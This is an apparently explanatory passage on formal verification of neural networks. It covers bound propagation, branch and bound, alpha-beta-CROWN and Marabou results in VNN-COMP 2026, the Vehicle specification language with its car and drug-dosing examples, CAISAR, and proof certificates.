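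The saving is much larger for the network that adds up the absolute values of 20 inputs. A solver with interval bounds needs at least 1,048,576 contradictions to prove that the sum is at most 20. With the triangles, each pair of ReLUs contributes at most 1, and adding the 20 bounds proves the claim without any splits.

The triangle is loosest at z = 0, where the ReLU returns 0 but the upper line allows −lu/(u − l). For inputs between −1 and 1 this gap is 0.5, and for inputs between −0.1 and 0.1 it is 0.05. A smaller epsilon-ball therefore settles more phases and tightens the triangles of the ReLUs that stay open.

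### Bound propagation and branching

Some claims do need a split. Consider this network, again with x between −1 and 1:

y = ReLU(x + 0.5) − 2·ReLU(x)

The largest possible y is 0.5, at x = 0. The input of the first ReLU lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so its upper line is 0.75(x + 1). The second ReLU has a minus sign, so an upper bound on y requires a lower bound on ReLU(x). Any line αx with a slope α between 0 and 1 will do. Substituting both lines gives

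y ≤ 0.75(x + 1) − 2αx = 0.75 + (0.75 − 2α)x

Since x lies between −1 and 1, the right-hand side is at most 0.75 + |0.75 − 2α|. This bound is 1.5 when α = 0 and 2 when α = 1, and it falls to 0.75 when α = 0.375.

In this method, called bound propagation, the verifier works backwards from the output, replacing each layer's ReLUs with lines until only the inputs are left. It then computes the bound at the worst corner of the input box. Most of the work is matrix multiplication like that used to run the network, which graphics cards do very fast. As with the tangent lines around a sigmoid, the verifier can adjust the slopes until the bound is tight enough.

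The bound of 0.75 immediately proves the claim y ≤ 0.8. The claim y ≤ 0.6 is also true, but the bound is too weak to prove it, so the verifier has to branch into two cases. For x ≥ 0, both ReLUs are active and y = 0.5 − x, which is at most 0.5. For x < 0, the second ReLU returns 0 and the first returns less than 0.5, so the claim holds in both cases.

This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound for the current case and closes the case if the bound is enough to prove the claim. Otherwise it picks an open ReLU, splits on its phase and repeats the calculation for both halves. The problem is still NP-complete, and the number of cases can grow exponentially. But the number of splits a query needs depends on its margin, and may range from none for a claim that holds easily to very many for one that barely holds.

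### Marabou and alpha-beta-CROWN

Marabou (2019) is the successor to Reluplex and, like it, is based on SMT solving. It is complete, meaning that with enough time it finds either a proof or a counterexample. According to Daggitt and colleagues, it represents a network as variables with constraints between them, so a query can relate outputs to inputs, as in y + 2x₀ − x₁ < 1.25. Vehicle supported Marabou first because verifiers based purely on bounds could only check whether a region of inputs leads to a region of outputs. One benchmark gets around this restriction by adding a connection that copies the network's inputs to its outputs, where the query can refer to them.

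Alpha-beta-CROWN relies much more heavily on bound propagation. In its developers' description, reproduced in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), "alpha" stands for the adjustable slopes, which the verifier improves by gradient ascent, the same kind of numerical optimisation used to train networks.

The "beta" concerns splits. In the case x ≥ 0 above, y equals 0.5 − x, but over the original range from −1 to 1 this expression can reach 1.5. The verifier has to make use of the fact that x is not negative. It adds βx with some β ≥ 0. This term is never negative in this case, so the bound stays valid:

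y ≤ 0.5 − x + βx

With β = 1, x cancels and the bound is 0.5. These multipliers serve the same purpose as the two values of 0.5 used to prove the AND neuron's type. A split only adds another multiplier to optimise, so the verifier can process many cases at once on a graphics card.

Alpha-beta-CROWN also adds cutting planes, which are linear conditions that remove impossible points from the relaxation. For smaller networks, it can pass its bounds to an optimiser such as Gurobi. These bounds allow a much tighter encoding of each ReLU than one very large constant would.

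### Network sizes and solve rates in 2026

VNN-COMP has compared neural network verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run all tools on rented machines of equal cost, and each query has a time limit. In 2026, 13 tools took part, and the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries. Alpha-beta-CROWN came first and solved 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that it also won the previous year. Marabou is not on the list of tools in either year.

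These are alpha-beta-CROWN's results on seven of the 2026 benchmarks:

| Networks | Constants | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu aircraft networks | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
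| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Tiny ImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The aircraft benchmark uses the ten properties from the Reluplex experiments. Reluplex needed 50 hours for one of them and timed out on another. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved every query within the 116-second limit, though some of the speedup comes from newer hardware.

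Two other rows are directly relevant to the 2020 libraries. Each sentence classifier has a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, twice as many as the Fashion-MNIST model named in StarChild's README, and each query had a limit of 20 seconds. The smallest of the fully connected classifiers recognises handwritten digits and has more than five times as many constants as the classifier that Komendantskaya and colleagues expected to overwhelm any SMT solver. The time limit on that benchmark averaged 30 seconds. However, only 25 of the 152 answers were proofs. The other 127 were counterexamples, which show that the network wasn't robust in those cases.

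The solve rates are a poor guide to how many ordinary images a verifier could handle. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes images that basic bound propagation can already verify, which makes it harder. The VGG16 result is less impressive than it looks because its queries range from changing one pixel to changing all of them, and changing one pixel leaves far fewer phases open than the network's size suggests.

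SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, shows roughly how much a solver can do without splitting. It searches for a counterexample, then tries bound propagation, and stops if neither works. It solved 1,551 queries, but only 544 of them by proof. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, it proved 120 properties and alpha-beta-CROWN proved 121. On the aircraft networks, it proved 54 and alpha-beta-CROWN proved 139, so splitting is still needed for these networks.

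Such solvers have also become easier to build. Over two months, two researchers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code write Vibecheck, which finished second with 3,108 solved queries.

### How Vehicle uses a verifier

Vehicle is a functional language for stating what a network should do. A specification declares the network's type and then a property:

```
@network
controller : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [1]

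@property
safe = forall x . safeInput x => safeOutput x
```

The type fixes the number of inputs and outputs. F* or Liquid Haskell would attach the logical condition to the type as a refinement, but here it is a separate declaration. In both cases, the condition is that for every input that satisfies the precondition, the output must satisfy the postcondition.

The compiler turns the property into queries in five steps.

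1. It reads the network's ONNX file and checks that the network has the declared type.
2. It replaces helper functions such as safeInput with their definitions, and splits "for all x" into one variable for each number in x.
3. It negates the claim, so that the solver will look for a counterexample. It rejects a property that mixes "for all" with "there exists".
4. It turns each remaining "or" into a separate query.
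5. It replaces each call of the network with variables for the inputs and outputs. If the property calls the network twice on the same input, both calls share these variables, since a second copy would make the query much harder.

Vehicle unfolds the property but not the network, whose weights stay in the ONNX file that Marabou reads directly. This avoids recursive functions over lists, fuel limits and boxed arithmetic, so most of the translation problems that StarChild may have had cannot occur.

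### The car that stays on the road

Daggitt and colleagues demonstrated Vehicle in 2022 with a car on a straight road that is 6 units wide, so its position must stay between −3 and 3. At every step the side wind can change by up to 1, and the position sensor can be wrong by up to 0.25. The network receives the current reading s′ and the previous reading s, and returns a change c in the car's sideways velocity. It must satisfy this condition whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25:

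−1.25 < c + 2s′ − s < 1.25

A short calculation shows why this keeps the car on the road. Let p be the previous position and p′ the current one. The old velocity and wind moved the car by p′ − p in the last step. In the next step they would move it by the same amount again, but the network changes the velocity by c and the wind changes by some amount d. The next position is therefore

p″ = p′ + (p′ − p) + c + d

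By the condition on the network, c equals −2s′ + s + e for some e between −1.25 and 1.25. Each reading is the true position plus a sensor error, so s′ = p′ + r′ and s = p + r. Substituting these makes both positions cancel:

p″ = −2r′ + r + e + d

The first, second and fourth terms are at most 0.5, 0.25 and 1 in size, and e is smaller than 1.25, so the car stays less than 3 units from the centre. The next reading is then within 3.25, so the condition applies again and the argument repeats for any number of steps.

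Agda, an interactive theorem prover, handles this induction. Marabou only has to prove the condition on c, which becomes two queries, one for each inequality. It proved both in about 20 seconds on an ordinary laptop.

The network has more than 20,000 nodes. Earlier Coq proofs about networks had worked with 10 or 20, so Daggitt and colleagues describe the result as an improvement of three orders of magnitude. The ratio is correct, but the Coq networks were represented inside the prover, whereas Agda has only this one's name and type. The condition is also easy to meet, since a single neuron that computes s − 2s′ makes e exactly 0, and the paper calls the size of the network "complete overkill" for the task. The example shows that a network's size need not add to the prover's work. It is weaker evidence that a verifier can prove difficult properties of networks this large.

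In the Agda file that Vehicle exports, the network is a postulate, a function that Agda accepts without a definition. The safety property is a theorem whose proof calls Vehicle. Vehicle then looks up the stored result instead of running Marabou again, because Agda users recheck their files often and would have to wait each time. It uses a hash, a short fingerprint of the ONNX file, to confirm that the network hasn't changed.

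### More provers and a medical device

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) extends Vehicle to Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. The paper contrasts this design with F* and Liquid Haskell, which build the specification language into the host language, and describes that approach as impractical for neural networks. For example, PyTorch's format has about 3,500 operators, while earlier attempts to represent trained networks in Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra supported three and still ran into problems of scale.

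Supporting each prover took fewer than 1,000 lines of code in Vehicle's compiler, plus a library in the prover. One difficulty was that Agda and Rocq distinguish between a Boolean, which a program can compute, and a proposition, which someone has to prove. Vehicle has only Booleans, because machine learning programmers may not know the distinction. The compiler now infers from context whether each expression should become a Boolean or a proposition. The team proved the car's safety in all four provers.

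A harder example is a device that gives patients the antibiotic vancomycin. Its network calculates a dose from the drug's present concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. Marabou proved that the present concentration plus the peak caused by the new dose never exceeds a safe limit. A Rocq proof of about 1,200 lines then extends this to any number of doses and every moment between them. The time of the peak involves a logarithm and may be irrational, so the Marabou query uses upper and lower approximations, and Rocq proves them valid.

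This network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLUs and 9,089 constants, slightly more than the 7,114 in StarChild's model. But it has only five inputs, and its developers trained it with the specification as an objective. The proof also uses a simplified model of the body and assumes that each dose comes no earlier than the peak of the previous one. As with the OR neuron that was robust near (1, 1), the property alone is a weak requirement, because a network that never gives any drug would also satisfy it.

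### CAISAR

CAISAR, from the French atomic energy commission CEA, was designed for the same problem with different priorities. Its language derives from WhyML, an established program verification language. Cordeiro and colleagues compare how CAISAR and Vehicle express the robustness of an image classifier. In both languages, the user writes a short definition and connects it to a file of images. The same property takes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, the standard query format.

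| | F* and Liquid Haskell | Vehicle | CAISAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the network is | In the program | In an ONNX file | In an external file |
| Solver | General-purpose | Marabou | Many specialised verifiers |
| Tensor sizes in types | Yes | Yes | No |
| Robustness condition | In a type or an assertion | In a separate property | In a separate goal |
| Link to larger proofs | In the same language | Export to four provers | None |

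CAISAR connects to far more tools than Vehicle and can combine several verifiers. But it has no dependent types, so a mismatch in tensor sizes that Vehicle's type checker would report may show up only at run time. As Daggitt and colleagues note, CAISAR also cannot pass its results to an interactive prover, so it would not help with the induction in the car example. For someone who only wants to know whether a classifier is robust, CAISAR's wider choice of solvers probably matters more than these limitations.

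### Trusting an outside tool

Rocq normally accepts a theorem only after its kernel, a small, well-studied program, has checked every step of the proof. The kernel cannot check what Marabou did. Rocq and Imandra therefore take the network's property as an axiom, and Agda relies on Vehicle's stored result. Isabelle treats the property as an assumption of the theorem, which is more transparent but no safer. If Marabou or Vehicle's compiler makes a mistake, the car could leave the road even though every step of the induction is correct. The proof also ignores rounding by treating the network's numbers as exact.

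Having to trust a specialised verifier is a real loss for Rocq users, who don't otherwise have to trust a solver. It matters less for F* users, who already trust Z3 and F*'s translation to SMT, because the verifier would replace one trusted solver with another.

In 2026 the competition's organisers counted 94 incorrect results for the tool NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for alpha-beta-CROWN, although these counts include missing counterexamples. The organisers can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it. A claim that none exists is much harder to check, and under the rules they accept it unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

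On the vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, 77 more than alpha-beta-CROWN. The benchmark's designers had already removed the images for which they could find adversarial examples, so the benchmark might not expose a verifier that wrongly reports proofs. Ladner and colleagues describe two benchmarks that test for such errors. One contains counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. The other turns 100 random 3-SAT formulas with known answers into ReLU networks, much like the construction used to prove that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. On the 3-SAT benchmark, 14 of SuperSimple's results counted as incorrect, compared with none of alpha-beta-CROWN's.

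Errors in the translation can be just as serious. The intermediate steps that Daggitt and colleagues print for the car example require 3.25 ≤ p₀ ≤ −3.25, with the limits reversed. This is presumably a misprint, but no number satisfies the condition, so a compiler that really produced it would get "unsat" for every network, and every controller would appear safe. In the same paper, Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could edit the exported Agda theorem without Vehicle detecting the change.

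### Proof certificates and a precise query language

One remedy is for the verifier to produce a certificate, a record of its proof that a simpler program can check. For a linear case, the multipliers are enough, as they were for the AND neuron. For a proof with splits, the certificate is a tree. Each fork records the ReLU that the verifier split on, and each leaf lists the multipliers that prove that case. The two-case proof of y ≤ 0.6 would have one fork and two leaves. The checker confirms, without searching, that the cases cover every possibility and that each calculation is right.

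Imandra already has a formally verified checker of this kind, which can import proofs from Marabou. But these proofs can be large, because the tree has one leaf for every closed case. A full certificate for the aircraft property that took Reluplex 548,496 splits would have more than half a million leaves. If the checker uses exact arithmetic to rule out rounding errors, each calculation is also much slower. Alpha-beta-CROWN gets much of its speed from using floating-point arithmetic on a graphics card instead.

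As of 2026, Vehicle does not import certificates. Daggitt and colleagues expect that it could easily do so, and in Isabelle a checked proof could replace the assumption about the network. The VNN-COMP organisers call requiring proofs for "unsat" answers a longer-term goal.

A certificate proves that a query has no solution, but interpreting that result requires knowing what the query means. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB did not precisely define its syntax or meaning, and solvers ended up accepting incompatible variants. *VNN-LIB 2.0* supplies a grammar, a type system and a mathematical definition of what each query means, all formalised in Agda. Each query now includes the type of number it uses, such as 32-bit floating point. These definitions make it possible for the first time to prove that Vehicle's compiler preserves the meaning of a specification.

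The network itself still lacks a precise meaning, because ONNX has no formal definition. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that its documentation describes convolution in one sentence, as an operator that takes an input and a filter "and computes the output". *VNN-LIB 2.0* therefore leaves the network's meaning open and lists exactly what a definition of each ONNX version must provide. A working group has been preparing a definition for part of ONNX since 2024 but has not announced a release date. Even so, benchmark designers have adopted the new query format quickly, and every benchmark in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had a version in that format.

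### Is the general-purpose solver the bottleneck?

The 2020 result from Kokke and colleagues may be due to their choice of solver rather than to refinement types. Vehicle also uses typed specifications, but it sends them to a specialised verifier and handles larger networks. The Reluplex experiments support this explanation, since Z3 failed there on queries that didn't come from a type checker.

The objection is convincing for the search through ReLU phases, though the term "general-purpose" needs qualification. NeuralSAT has the same overall design as Z3, and it came fourth in 2026, solving 2,637 queries (78%). Its arithmetic part, unlike Z3's, uses bounds like those above to reason about networks. The obstacle is therefore Z3's lack of a good way to reason about a ReLU before choosing its phase, not the design of SMT solvers.

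The objection is weaker for StarChild itself, because Vehicle replaced the solver and also moved the weights out of the program and the robustness condition out of the type. The experiments in Imandra showed that how matrices are stored can determine whether a proof succeeds, even with the same prover. If F* failed on StarChild's larger model while it was still checking the lists of weights, alpha-beta-CROWN would never have received a query. A cleaner test would replace only Z3 and keep StarChild's types and its representation of the network.

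Refinement types do not inherently require the type checker to read a network's weights. A language could give an external network a refined type and use a verifier to prove that the network satisfies it, much as Vehicle does with a property stated separately from the type. The programmer could not then reason about the network's layers inside the language. Daggitt and colleagues accept this limitation for Vehicle and say they know of no practical control system that needs such reasoning.

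### Networks that remain out of reach

The VGG16 result shows that a solver can verify properties of a network that has many constants. The number of open phases and how loosely the lines enclose each operation matter more. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 constants, and the queries allow each pixel to change by only 1/255, a single grey level, but alpha-beta-CROWN still left 38% of these queries undecided. Transformers multiply variables by one another and apply softmax in their inner layers, and straight lines enclose these operations much less tightly than they enclose a ReLU.

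Verifiers did worse on binarised networks, which restrict weights or activations to −1 and 1. On 45 queries about traffic-sign classifiers, alpha-beta-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, and no tool found any proofs.

Training a network to be easy to verify helps only up to a point. One benchmark contains six image classifiers trained this way. Its designer deliberately included very hard queries, and alpha-beta-CROWN solved 38 of the 60. The designer had also run alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. One network classifies 83.5% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly. For changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, the verifier proved it both correct and robust on 66.0% of the images and timed out on 6.6%. Another network, trained for changes of up to 8/255, is correct on 57.2% of the images and provably robust on 35.5%. Only 1.3% of those runs timed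 out, so a faster verifier would hardly raise the 35.5%, and a larger increase would require a more robust network.

Language models are much further from what these solvers can verify. The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP receive their 30 inputs from a language model, but the queries concern only the small network that follows it. Each proof covers a box around the numbers that the language model produced for a sentence and some generated rewordings. The numbers for a new rewording may fall outside that box, where the proof does not apply.
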